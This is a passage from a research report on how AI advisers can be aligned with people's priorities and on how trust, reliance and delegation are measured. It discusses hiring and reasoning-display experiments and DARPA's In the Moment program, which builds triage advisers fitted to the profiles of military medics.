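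The 2-point gain is the better estimate of how much changing the adviser can help, because only the AI's estimates differed between those two groups. In the other comparison, participants also saw different cards and so made different mistakes in their first guesses. The researchers separated right first guesses from wrong ones, but this only partly corrects for the difference. However, recalibration removed less than half of the alignment error, so a closer fit might help more.

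The experiment also does not confirm that the limit in the theory was what held people back. The best score a rational player could get hardly differed between the groups, but the groups' actual scores differed more. People may instead find well-aligned estimates easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn more efficiently how best to decide.

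The AI and the participant also disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group, which gave the AI more chances to correct a wrong guess. An adviser can therefore be well aligned with a person's confidence and still disagree with them often.

### Displayed reasoning and knowledge that only the human has

People and AIs can also make different mistakes because they know different things. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect what only they know. Its 752 participants acted as hiring managers and judged candidates who had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that weighted these scores by 1, 1.2 and 1.5 respectively determined who should be hired, so personality fit mattered most. Participants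 did not see the formula and had to learn from ten past decisions.

Throughout the experiment, the researchers gave the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only the education and experience scores. Participants saw the same two scores for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20, they also saw the third score, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants decided first on their own and again after seeing the AI's recommendation, and they earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning, one line of reasoning or three.

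| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions agreeing with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions agreeing with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, and all became more accurate. But those who saw reasoning stayed closer to the AI's answers and gained less from the extra information. The length of the reasoning made little difference to agreement. Chen and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning makes people trust the AI too much and use their own knowledge too little.

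They measured trust by agreement, which is closer to reliance as defined here but also includes decisions on which the participant already agreed with the AI. The accuracy result is also hard to interpret. Reasoning modestly improved accuracy while both sides had the same information, so the groups that saw it started from a higher level, and a smaller gain from there does not necessarily mean that they used personality fit less well. The groups' final accuracy in the second half is a better guide to whether reasoning did any harm than the size of their gains.

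The reasoning was also tidier than a model's raw reasoning. To make it short enough to read, the researchers had a language model rewrite Gemini's original text. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the extensive version, and for a clear and unambiguous decision in the brief one, without phrases such as "difficult to decide". Chen and colleagues suggest that raw reasoning might help people judge an AI because it includes doubts and self-checks, but these instructions would have removed many of them. The results may therefore describe the effect of reading a confident argument better than the effect of seeing how an AI reached its answer.

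In an experiment on reason alignment, the baseline adviser should also give reasons. If only the matching adviser did, participants might follow it more closely just because it gave reasons. The two sets of reasons should also express similar amounts of doubt. If a researcher edits the hesitation out of only one set, the sets will differ in expressed doubt as well as in whose priorities they reflect.

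## What is measured: preference, trust, reliance and delegation

The main measures, in rising order of commitment, are a preference between described advisers, a trust rating, a change of answer after advice, the choice of a delegate, and delegation with real consequences. Chen and colleagues counted agreement with the AI as trust, Bhat and colleagues had students move a slider, and Park and colleagues asked people which adviser they would let act for them. Moving a slider has no consequences for a participant, while handing over a decision can have serious ones, so an adviser may do well on one measure and badly on another.

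### Preferences between descriptions

In the simplest case, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people about three imaginary, equally accurate AIs. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like AI in five of 16 fields, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. For fixing software, comparing investment risks and flagging card fraud, participants tended to prefer the machine-like AI, which explained itself but could reason in an unfamiliar way. For scheduling meetings and predicting the weather, they tended to prefer the AI that could not explain itself.

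The flattering description of the human-like AI may have increased support for it. One participant repeated the phrase "thoughtful, informed person", in quotation marks, to explain when they would want such an AI. Many others wrote that they wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer. The machine-like AI would have explained this just as accurately as the human-like one, so their reason counted only against the AI that could not explain itself.

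A later part of the survey is more directly about alignment with the participant. Keswani and colleagues asked people to rank six AIs for self-driving cars and for kidney allocation, and told them that all six would match their own considered decisions equally well. Participants ranked a human-like AI they could not adjust above a machine-like AI they could adjust. But the survey nearly told them which to prefer, because it described the machine-like process as very different from the one "you would want to use".

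Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust when the stakes were low and when they were high. The average rating for making the same decision as the participant was 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high. Ratings for the other four qualities rose by 0.55 to 0.80 points, with a clear explanation gaining the most. People seem to care more about similar reasoning when the stakes are high, but the importance they give to the other qualities increases more.

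A survey like this records what people think they would want in an adviser, but they may not recognise that quality when one has it, as Mehrotra and colleagues found in their hostage experiment.

### Trust ratings

A trust rating at least follows some experience of the adviser, but it still predicts behaviour poorly. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Trust is the Same*, a study of 298 people who imagined working in a university's student support office. Each person judged from grades and background whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about four of the students. Participants then filled in a trust questionnaire.

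The trust scores correlated at only 0.25 with how often people's final answers agreed with the AI. Among people who answered once before seeing the advice, the scores also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched to the AI's answer. Trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in each behaviour. The two behaviours correlated at 0.70 with each other.

Trust in an AI and reliance on it can differ because reliance also depends on how much people trust themselves. Participants who said they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less than others did but relied on it about as much, perhaps because they had no better guide. People can also agree often with an AI that has no influence on them. Spillner and colleagues point out that they may simply have the same intuitions as the AI. Researchers who build an adviser to match a participant produce this kind of agreement on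 purpose, so the agreement rate is a particularly poor measure of reliance in alignment experiments.

Trust ratings are not much safer to interpret. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can express high trust in a system that aligns with them without having assessed its advice.

### Changing an answer after advice

When participants answer both before and after seeing advice, researchers can measure how far it moved them. For numerical answers, the standard measure is the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

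weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, the weight given to the advice is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person did not move, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted the advice. A negative weight means they moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they moved past it. On average, people move about 30% of the way toward the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise reports that people stick too closely to their first estimates.

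*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) also interprets the weight on advice as a measure of how precise people think the advice is compared with their own estimate. If people average the two estimates by how precise they think each is, a weight of w means that they treat the advice as w / (1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. At 0.75 they treat it as three times as precise, and at 0.30 as less than half as precise.

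The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who moves from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 has a weight of 3, although they hardly moved, and someone who started at 60 has an undefined weight because the formula divides by zero. An adviser fitted to the participant will often give advice this close to their first estimate. If the researcher drops such cases, the comparison includes only those where the fitted adviser was least like the participant.

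Researchers often set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which hides people who moved away from the advice. Another remedy is to divide the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. This always gives a number from 0 to 1 but loses the direction of the move. If the person in the example had moved from 40 down to 30, the ordinary weight would be −0.5, but this method would give 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like a modest step towards the advice.

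Rosbach and colleagues avoided the division by fitting one statistical model to all the answers. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In the model, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Some of this apparent influence may arise because an expert who ignored the AI and looked at the image afresh would still tend to give an answer close to an accurate AI's estimate, since both would be estimating the same thing. A group that repeated the task without advice would show how much.

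Most dilemmas have no numerical answer. When participants choose between two patients, researchers can count how often those who disagree with the adviser switch to its choice. They could also ask participants before and after the advice how strongly they favour one patient, from 0 to 100. This would detect participants who became less sure but did not switch.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice can change how they respond to it. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who answered first accepted wrong advice more often than those who saw the advice immediately. Some earlier researchers had found the opposite. Comparing two advisers within one procedure is therefore safer than comparing reliance rates from experiments with different procedures.

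### Relying on the right advice

When a task has right answers, researchers also test whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), and eight measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Eight measured agreement and eight measured switching. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies with no measure of appropriate reliance, so these counts probably overstate how careful the field is as a whole.

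The usual measure of over-reliance is the share of an adviser's wrong recommendations that the participant's answers match. It overstates reliance on an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the participant. For example, a participant might ignore all advice and answer 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. If an adviser is wrong on 20 questions, all of which the participant also gets wrong, over-reliance is 100% even though the advice had no influence. If the adviser's 20 errors are independent of the participant's and only six overlap, over-reliance is 30%.

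About half of the studies used newer measures that avoid this by counting only disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Relative self-reliance is undefined for the adviser that shares all its errors with the participant, because that adviser is never wrong when the participant is right.

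*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two mistakes people make when relying on AI advice. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. The paper distinguishes these mistakes by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

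Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on 40 yes/no questions. Twenty are routine, and the AI is right on 16 of them. The other 20 are unusual, and the AI is right on only six. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the routine questions and the participant on the unusual ones, and gets 16 + 14 = 30 right. Three participants might do the following, choosing at random within each kind of question:

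| | Follows AI on routine questions | Follows AI on unusual questions | Expected right answers | Lost by relying too much | Lost by following it in the wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 10 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 15 | 15 | 21 | 4 | 5 |
| Cal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Ana and Ben both follow the AI 30 times, when 20 would be ideal. Ana gets 26 answers right, the most anyone can get by following it 30 times, so she and Ben each lose four by relying too much. Ben loses another five because he can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Cal follows the AI the ideal 20 times but gets the fewest right. Always following the AI would give 22 right answers, more than Ben or Cal gets.

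The distinction changed the interpretation of a 2021 experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had not helped because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions lowered it far more. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering their judgments alongside the AI's. An experiment like that can hardly show how well people combine their own judgment with an AI's.

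This method requires a right answer, a score for each outcome and the participant's own answer before the advice. It also works only if the participant adopts one of the two answers, so it does not cover someone who settles on 55 when the two answers are 40 and 60. In the kidney dilemma, a researcher can count how often people switch to the adviser's choice after disagreeing with it, but cannot say whether they switch too often, because the dilemma has no right answer.

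One substitute would be the participant's own judgment after a week of reflection. Over-reliance would then mean following advice that the participant later rejects. But the advice may also have shaped the later judgment, so some participants would need to reflect without having seen any advice.

### Choosing a delegate

In a forced choice, participants must pick one adviser to decide for them. This removes differences in how people use rating scales, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer one adviser. Suppose 80 of 100 people trust a matching adviser one point more than a baseline adviser, and the other 20 trust the baseline adviser four points more. The average ratings are equal, yet the matching adviser wins the forced choice by 80 to 20. Both results are valid, but a company that could offer only one adviser might care about the 20 people who strongly prefer the baseline.

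A forced choice also hides people who want no delegate. When Park and colleagues let participants refuse every adviser, refusals rose as the advisers gained autonomy. If they had required a choice, those people would have counted as supporters of one of the advisers. Researchers who give military medics forced choices face the same problem. An easy solution is to ask participants which adviser they prefer and then whether they would let it decide.

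### Delegation with consequences

In the alignment experiments described so far, delegation was hypothetical. Real delegation would require participants to irreversibly hand over a decision before seeing what the adviser will choose, and that choice would have to take effect.

Researchers can carry out an adviser's decision for real when it concerns money, though not when it concerns kidneys. One of Park and colleagues' tasks was to divide $1,000 among charities, and a researcher could donate a smaller real sum according to the chosen adviser's decision. To measure how much people value keeping control, the researcher could also let participants give up part of their payment to make the decision themselves.

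Participants may delegate more often if doing so actually saves them time, and less often if they would feel responsible for a bad result. Some may delegate so that someone else takes the blame, as the buckpassers studied by Mei and colleagues might. Comparison with a baseline adviser helps to separate the effects of these motives from the effect of alignment.

The payment also has to suit the question. If participants earn money for right answers, they have a reason to choose the more accurate adviser regardless of its values. In a dilemma with no right answer, the decision itself has to have a real consequence, such as determining which charity gets the money.

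### Did participants notice the style?

Researchers cannot learn about reasoning style from any of these measures if participants did not notice it. They test for this with a manipulation check, which measures whether participants perceived the difference the experiment was meant to create.

Park and colleagues had 42 annotators check 80 replies, for a total of 408 judgments. The annotators had to identify both the recommendation and the value at least 85% of the time. Accuracy could differ by no more than five percentage points between annotators who held a reply's value and those who did not, since a value that only its supporters can recognise would make a poor test. But a five-point difference is meaningful only across many replies. Each reply received about five judgments, so a single mistake changes its score by about 20 points.

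The researchers had asked the annotators to look for values, but participants in the main experiment were choosing an adviser and may not have looked for them. The attention checks covered the content of the dilemmas, so a participant could pass them without noticing how any adviser reasoned.

A stricter check would be to show participants a new case and ask them what each adviser would recommend. Participants who understand that an adviser recommends giving the kidney to whoever has waited at least three years longer should be able to predict its next choice. This check, like a question about perceived similarity, should come after the main measures. Researchers should also ask whether one adviser seemed more competent, warmer or surer of itself, because participants may have noticed such differences as well as the intended one.

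Excluding everyone who fails the check can undo the random assignment. If careless readers notice a mismatched adviser but overlook a matching one, the exclusion removes more of them from the matching group, and the groups then differ in more than their adviser. Researchers should report the result for everyone and use the check to interpret it, especially if it is null.

### Enough cases and wordings

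Even when everyone notices an adviser's style, its success may be due to one dilemma or one well-written sentence. To support a claim about the style, researchers have to present it in several dilemmas and with several wordings.

Adding participants does not make up for having too few dilemmas. Park and colleagues used eight, and the reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned one by an average of 8.3 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that this lead has a standard deviation of about 20 points across dilemmas. With eight dilemmas, the choice of dilemmas alone would give the average a standard error of about 20 / √8 = 7 points, even with a million participants. With 32 dilemmas, it would be about 3.5 points. Park and colleagues calculated their margin of error by resampling participants but not dilemmas, so it indicates how the result might change with other people facing the same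 eight dilemmas but gives little indication of how it might change with other dilemmas.

The wording of the descriptions should also be varied. The survey by Keswani and colleagues covered 16 fields but used the same description of each AI throughout, so any advantage from the word "thoughtful" affected all 16. Randomly assigning participants to different descriptions, some without that word, would have shown whether the preference persisted. A language model can easily produce such variants, as long as people check them, but variants from a single model may share similar phrasing. Using several writers, whether people or models, would make it less likely that participants are responding to one writer's style.

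## Medical triage: a full test from profile to delegation

DARPA's In the Moment program carries out every step of such an experiment. Its researchers profile medics, build advisers that resemble or oppose them, and record whether the medics trust these advisers and would delegate decisions to them. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology were to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research were to build the advisers, and CACI International was to run the evaluation. Separating these jobs should make it harder for the builders to tailor the test to their own systems, but the separation is incomplete, because the presentation of the main results lists researchers from Kitware and BBN as well as CACI.

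### Why the program uses cases that divide experts

Matt Turek, the program's manager, called a decision difficult if trusted decision-makers disagree about it, no answer is correct, and uncertainty, time pressure and conflicting values complicate the choice. The experiment depends on this disagreement, because if every experienced medic would treat the same casualty first, every competent adviser would too, and all the advisers would match a given medic equally well. And because there is no correct answer, medics cannot prefer an adviser for being right more often.

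They may still think that an adviser has made a medical mistake. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a system for steering language models with prompts, includes a case in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. The baseline adviser treats the thief first because of his injuries. An adviser set to reward good conduct treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit". A medic trained to start with the worst injuries might reject the second adviser as incompetent, regardless of the medic's views on thieves. Giving both patients comparable injuries avoids this problem, and British researchers did so in cases about loyalty to one's own side.

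*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, which is closer to this report's definition of delegation than to its definition of trust. The evaluation team measured trust ratings and delegation separately, so the two sets of results can be distinguished.

### From a medic's answers to three advisers

The main results come from slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They profiled medics on four decision-maker attributes. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

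| Attribute | What a high scorer gives priority to | What a high scorer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Patients who are less to blame for the situation | Treat the victim of an attack before the attacker |
| Affiliation focus | Patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit | Treat a soldier from the unit before an equally injured stranger |
| Personal safety | The medic's own safety when there is danger | Wait for gunfire to stop before reaching a casualty |
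| Search or stay | Searching for more patients over treating current ones | Leave a stable patient to look for others |

None of these attributes measures medical skill, and two equally good medics could score at opposite ends of each.

Medics first answered a set of test cases. The researchers then compared each medic's answers with a set of targets, which are profiles an adviser can imitate, and picked the targets most and least aligned with that medic. A simplified example with made-up scores from 0 to 1 shows how this can work for all four attributes at once. It uses straight-line distance, whereas Cohn and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers.

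| | Merit | Affiliation | Safety | Search | Distance from medic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Target P | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Target Q | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Target R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

This medic's aligned adviser would follow target P, and the misaligned one would follow target Q. The baseline adviser would have no target and decide as the underlying AI does by default. The medic would see decisions by all three and rate how much they trust each one.

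The contrast is larger for some medics than for others. By this measure, a medic who scores 0.5 on everything can be at most 1.0 away from any target, while one who scores 0 or 1 on everything can be up to 2.0 away. A misaligned adviser therefore tends to differ less from medics with scores near the middle. McVay and colleagues accounted for this by analysing how trust varied with an alignment score, calculated from the medic's answers and the decisions the medic saw.

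A single score for four attributes can also hide an important difference. Some medics might accept an adviser that leaves patients to search for others but not one that favours its own unit, even if both differences lowered the score equally.

### Steering a language model with instructions

Kitware, an American software company, built its advisers from language models. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on 62 written triage scenarios covering six attributes, including moral desert, which is closely related to merit focus. Each scenario's author labelled its choices as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The model's instructions defined the attribute and described how someone high or low on it behaves.

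Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Hu and colleagues also tried asking several times. They asked five times with instructions matching the target and five times with the opposite instructions, then subtracted the votes. Suppose that an adviser is supposed to reward good conduct, but the model usually prefers to treat the worst injuries:

| Instructions | Votes for the thief | Votes for the person who stopped him |
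|---|---|---|
| Reward good conduct | 3 | 2 |
| Ignore conduct | 5 | 0 |
| Difference | −2 | 2 |

A simple majority under the intended instructions would choose the thief. After the subtraction, the adviser chooses the other person.

This made a clear difference for Llama 2 13B, the most steerable of the four models tested. The table shows how often it made the intended choice, averaged over the six attributes:

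| | Target: high | Target: low |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions about the attribute | 49% | 51% |
| Instructions, asked once | 80% | 76% |
| Instructions, five votes | 80% | 76% |
| Instructions, five votes minus five opposite votes | 83% | 86% |

Subtracting the opposite votes may help simply because it cancels part of the model's default preference, as it does in the example. Hu and colleagues suggest that the opposite votes may help the model identify which answer is wrong, but the model answers each question separately, and the votes are combined afterwards.

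Another model, Falcon 7B, made the intended choice for low targets 39% of the time both with and without instructions. A researcher who assumed it had followed the instructions would have compared two advisers that behaved almost identically.

The averages also weight all six attributes equally, although protocol focus had only three scenarios and utilitarianism had 21, so each protocol scenario affected the overall result seven times as much as each utilitarianism scenario. An adviser that makes the intended choice 85% of the time, with independent errors, will complete six cases without an error only about 38% of the time. Scoring the decisions that participants see, as McVay and colleagues did, is safer than relying on the target in the instructions.

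### When the decision fits but the reason does not

Two examples from Hu and colleagues show how hard it is to set an adviser's reasons as well as its decisions. In one, a medic and an inexperienced colleague have six casualties to treat. They can work together on all six, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or treat three each, giving the medic's patients a high chance and the colleague's a low one. The second option is labeled as high risk aversion.

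That label fits the definition that Hu and colleagues use, a preference for outcomes that vary less, though it may surprise readers who think of spreading care evenly as the cautious choice. If a moderate chance is 50%, a high one 90% and a low one 10%, both options save three people on average, but the standard deviation of the number of survivors is 1.2 for treating everyone together and 0.7 for dividing them. A medic who treated everyone together to avoid leaving three people with a low chance would therefore score as a risk-taker.

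When instructed to be risk-averse, Llama 2 showed decision alignment without clear reason alignment. It chose to divide the patients, as intended, but its main argument was that treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate. The scenario does not state this, and the argument has more to do with saving the most lives than with avoiding uncertainty.

In the other example, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition inside the shop. Keeping the robber in the ambulance counts as high on continuing care, the tendency to stay with current patients. But someone might unload him because he is to blame, without any general wish to switch patients. The model kept him, citing continuity of care, and added that it would be wrong to judge whether a patient deserves treatment.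 A medic who shared only one of these reasons might find the adviser much less like-minded than its score suggested.

The repeated voting creates a further problem for explanations. The decision came from the votes of all ten of the model's answers, but Hu and colleagues took the explanation from only one, picked at random from those that supported the winning choice.

### Rating the options and measuring the distance

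A later version gave the language model a smaller role. Kitware (2025) explained the change by saying that earlier approaches could not match a person's attributes finely enough and suffered from the models' own biases. In the new method, the model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the target:

distance = |option's rating − target|

Suppose that treating the victim of an attack rates 0.9 on merit focus and treating the attacker rates 0.1. With a target of 0.8, the distances are 0.1 and 0.7, so the adviser treats the victim. With a target of 0.2, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so it treats the attacker. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) notes that the ratings don't depend on the target, so a researcher can reuse them for every adviser. The aligned and misaligned advisers then differ only in their targets, which gives better experimental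 control than giving each adviser different instructions.

The final step is also as easy to check as a written rule, although the model's explanation of a rating is not.

An adviser with a target between the extremes can still behave like an extreme one. With the ratings above, an adviser with a target of 0.6 treats the victim because 0.6 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. If every case had similar ratings, it would treat the victim every time, just like an adviser with a target of 1 and unlike a medic who favoured the victim in 60% of cases. To make moderate advisers behave moderately, researchers need cases whose ratings vary, so that the midpoint between the two options' ratings is sometimes above the target and sometimes below it.

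With several attributes, the method also has to work out which ones are relevant to a case. For example, a patient's unit should not affect a decision between two civilians. Kitware says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that it added a prediction of each attribute's relevance to handle such cases.

### Deciding from earlier cases

The other builders used case-based reasoning, in which a program looks for an earlier case similar to the new one and adapts what was done then. In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues used it with profiling methods and data from BBN and Soar Technology and a triage simulation from CACI. A related paper, *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios* (2024), describes a method that combines past cases with medical knowledge, probabilities and decision-makers' personal traits, and is meant to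 justify each action in terms people can follow.

For example, suppose the program has to recommend whether a medic with a high merit focus should treat a wounded attacker or a wounded victim. It might find an earlier case in which a medic with a similar profile treated an injured bystander before the driver who had hit her, and recommend treating the victim. The researcher can inspect this precedent more easily than the origins of a language model's rating. But the method depends on having suitable cases and a good measure of similarity. If the driver in the earlier case was also less badly hurt, the medic's choice might reflect medical need rather than blame.

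Testing two such different kinds of adviser is useful because they should have different faults. If medics prefer a matching adviser whichever kind it is, the preference is less likely to be due to quirks of the language model. The program has also compared the two approaches outside triage, in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

### What medics trusted and chose

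Cohn and colleagues had found a consistent effect of alignment only after rescoring their data, but other studies in the program gave clearer results. In May 2025, Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented an initial test of the approach in *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. A longer paper with Summerville as lead author, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, followed in October and reports two studies. In one, participants' alignment with other decision-makers predicted their trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. In the other, which used a more medically realistic scenario and two types of AI algorithm, alignment predicted both trust and willingness to use the AI.

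The evaluation by McVay and colleagues provides more detail about the size of the effect. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, of whom 52 were combat medics and most of the rest were emergency technicians, nurses, physician assistants or paramedics. Their results cover 64 of these people:

| | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, one attribute at a time | r = .22, p = .002 | 189 ratings by 63 people |
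| Trust, several attributes together | r = .23, p < .001 | 256 ratings by 64 people |
| Delegation, several attributes together | Aligned adviser chosen over baseline in 85% of forced choices | 256 observations |

The 85% matches the program's second-phase goal, which Kitware describes as raising the preference for aligned advisers over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. If the 256 observations are independent choices, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. They are probably not independent, because they came from only 64 people. But even if each person had made the same choice every time, the margin would be about 9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

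Alignment also predicted which adviser people preferred, with an odds ratio of 2.75. A one-unit increase in alignment would therefore raise the chance of preferring the aligned adviser from 50% to 73%. McVay and colleagues do not define the unit, so readers can tell the direction of the effect but not how much alignment it takes.

These figures come from slides, which lack other details that a full paper would normally include. McVay and colleagues do not explain why they left out 11 of the 75 recruits, or how they allowed for each person giving several ratings. They also do not give average trust in each of the three advisers, so readers cannot tell whether medics trusted the aligned adviser more than the baseline or mainly distrusted the misaligned one.

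### How a weak correlation fits with a lopsided choice

A correlation of .22 or .23 means that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with 85% of choices going to the aligned adviser, because the two figures measure different things.

Suppose eight medics rate their trust in a baseline adviser from 1 to 10. The most sceptical gives it 1, the next gives it 2, and so on up to 8. Each medic then rates the aligned adviser one point higher. Across all 16 ratings, the correlation between alignment and trust is only .21, because the medics differ from one another much more than the advisers do. Yet all eight would choose the aligned adviser, because each medic compares only their own two ratings.

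The reported p values are roughly what an ordinary correlation across all the ratings would give, which suggests that differences between medics contributed to the 95%, though they probably don't fully explain it. If medics had simply chosen the adviser they rated higher, and the average advantage of alignment was the same for everyone, differences between medics would have to account for at least about nine-tenths of the remaining variation to produce an 85% majority. If they accounted for half, the majority would be only about 60 to 70%. Ratings are seldom consistent enough to reach nine-tenths, so the direct comparison probably drew attention to differences that medics had not fully reflected in their ratings. The forced choice was also between the aligned adviser and the baseline, while the trust analysis included the misaligned adviser.

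The baseline may have made the choice easier. McVay and colleagues report that the difference in alignment between the aligned and baseline advisers was greater than the variation in attribute scores among people. This is evidence that the AI can be steered, as they argue, but it also means that the contrast was larger than medics would usually find between themselves and a colleague.

Suppose most medics score between 0.4 and 0.7 on personal safety, while a language model with its default behaviour chooses to run towards every casualty under fire and scores 0.1. Nearly every medic, including those who scored 0.4 or 0.7, would prefer an adviser that scored 0.55 to the default model. The experiment would then show that medics prefer an adviser that behaves like a medic, but not that each medic prefers one that behaves like them. The researchers could test for this individual preference by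 offering each medic a choice between an adviser fitted to them and one fitted to another randomly chosen medic.

As in the civilian study by Smith and colleagues, medics may have preferred the aligned adviser because it agreed with their decisions rather than because it shared their priorities. Medics who wanted no delegate still had to pick one of the two advisers, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how many would hand over a decision.

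### Virtual reality

The test cases give medics a few written options, whereas in real triage they have to notice casualties, move between them and decide when to stop treating one. McVay and colleagues therefore had medics work in a virtual-reality scene where they could act more freely. They report that the attribute scores predicted several things about how medics behaved there:

- the order in which they treated casualties
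- whom they chose to evacuate
- how they tagged casualties, which in triage means marking their priority
- effects related to proximity
- their response when the researchers introduced a threat

This makes it less likely that the profiles only capture how people answer written questions. A medic who prioritises personal safety in a questionnaire could easily behave differently when a threat appears on the screen. But the slides don't report effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether the scores predicted behaviour well or only slightly better than chance.

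The virtual-reality work also tests only the profile. A medic's written answers partly predict what the medic will do in a freer setting, but the work did not test whether the medic would delegate to a matching AI in that setting, with casualties waiting and less time to compare advisers.

### The British trials

British researchers have since combined virtual reality with a test of delegation. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that the British government's defence laboratory held with DARPA in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Researchers profiled participants using desktop scenarios and then virtual reality. The attributes included merit and affiliation, as in the American evaluation, but the length and quality of life a patient could expect replaced personal safety and search or stay.

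An AI then imitated a lead medic who was either aligned or misaligned with the participant. Participants reviewed this medic's responses and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

This study reverses the Wizard of Oz method by having a machine pose as a person. Like Cohn and colleagues' choice to withhold the decision-maker's identity, this keeps medics' attitudes to AI from influencing their answers, but it leaves open whether they would delegate as readily to an adviser they knew was an AI.

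People routinely delegate decisions to colleagues with similar training, and they can hold a colleague responsible afterwards. A medic who agrees to delegate to this "lead medic" might change their mind on learning that it is an AI. Researchers could measure this by telling participants and then repeating the question, or by telling a randomly chosen half of them from the start.

Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives neither the number of participants nor any results. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis was still under way. So far, the trials show only that the procedure can be used with another country's forces.

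### From triage to cyber defence

DARPA originally planned to spend the program's second phase on mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 also extends the work to cybersecurity, where confidentiality, integrity and availability conflict. When hackers enter a hospital's network, for example, disconnecting its servers would protect patients' records but could leave doctors unable to read them. Security officers might disagree about whether to disconnect at once or keep the system running until the night shift has printed what it needs.

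Such a choice can divide experts as triage does, but it would be harder to separate the effect of alignment from that of accuracy. There is a right answer about whether the intruder was about to copy the records, so an adviser may disconnect the servers because it misjudged the threat rather than because it puts confidentiality first. To measure the effect of alignment, researchers would have to give every adviser the same estimate of the danger and vary only its priorities.

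Kitware says it is testing automated cyber-defence agents in simulations, and its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) again names cybersecurity as part of the second phase. But neither account reports whether security staff trust an aligned agent more or delegate to it more often. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence only as a possible direction for future research.

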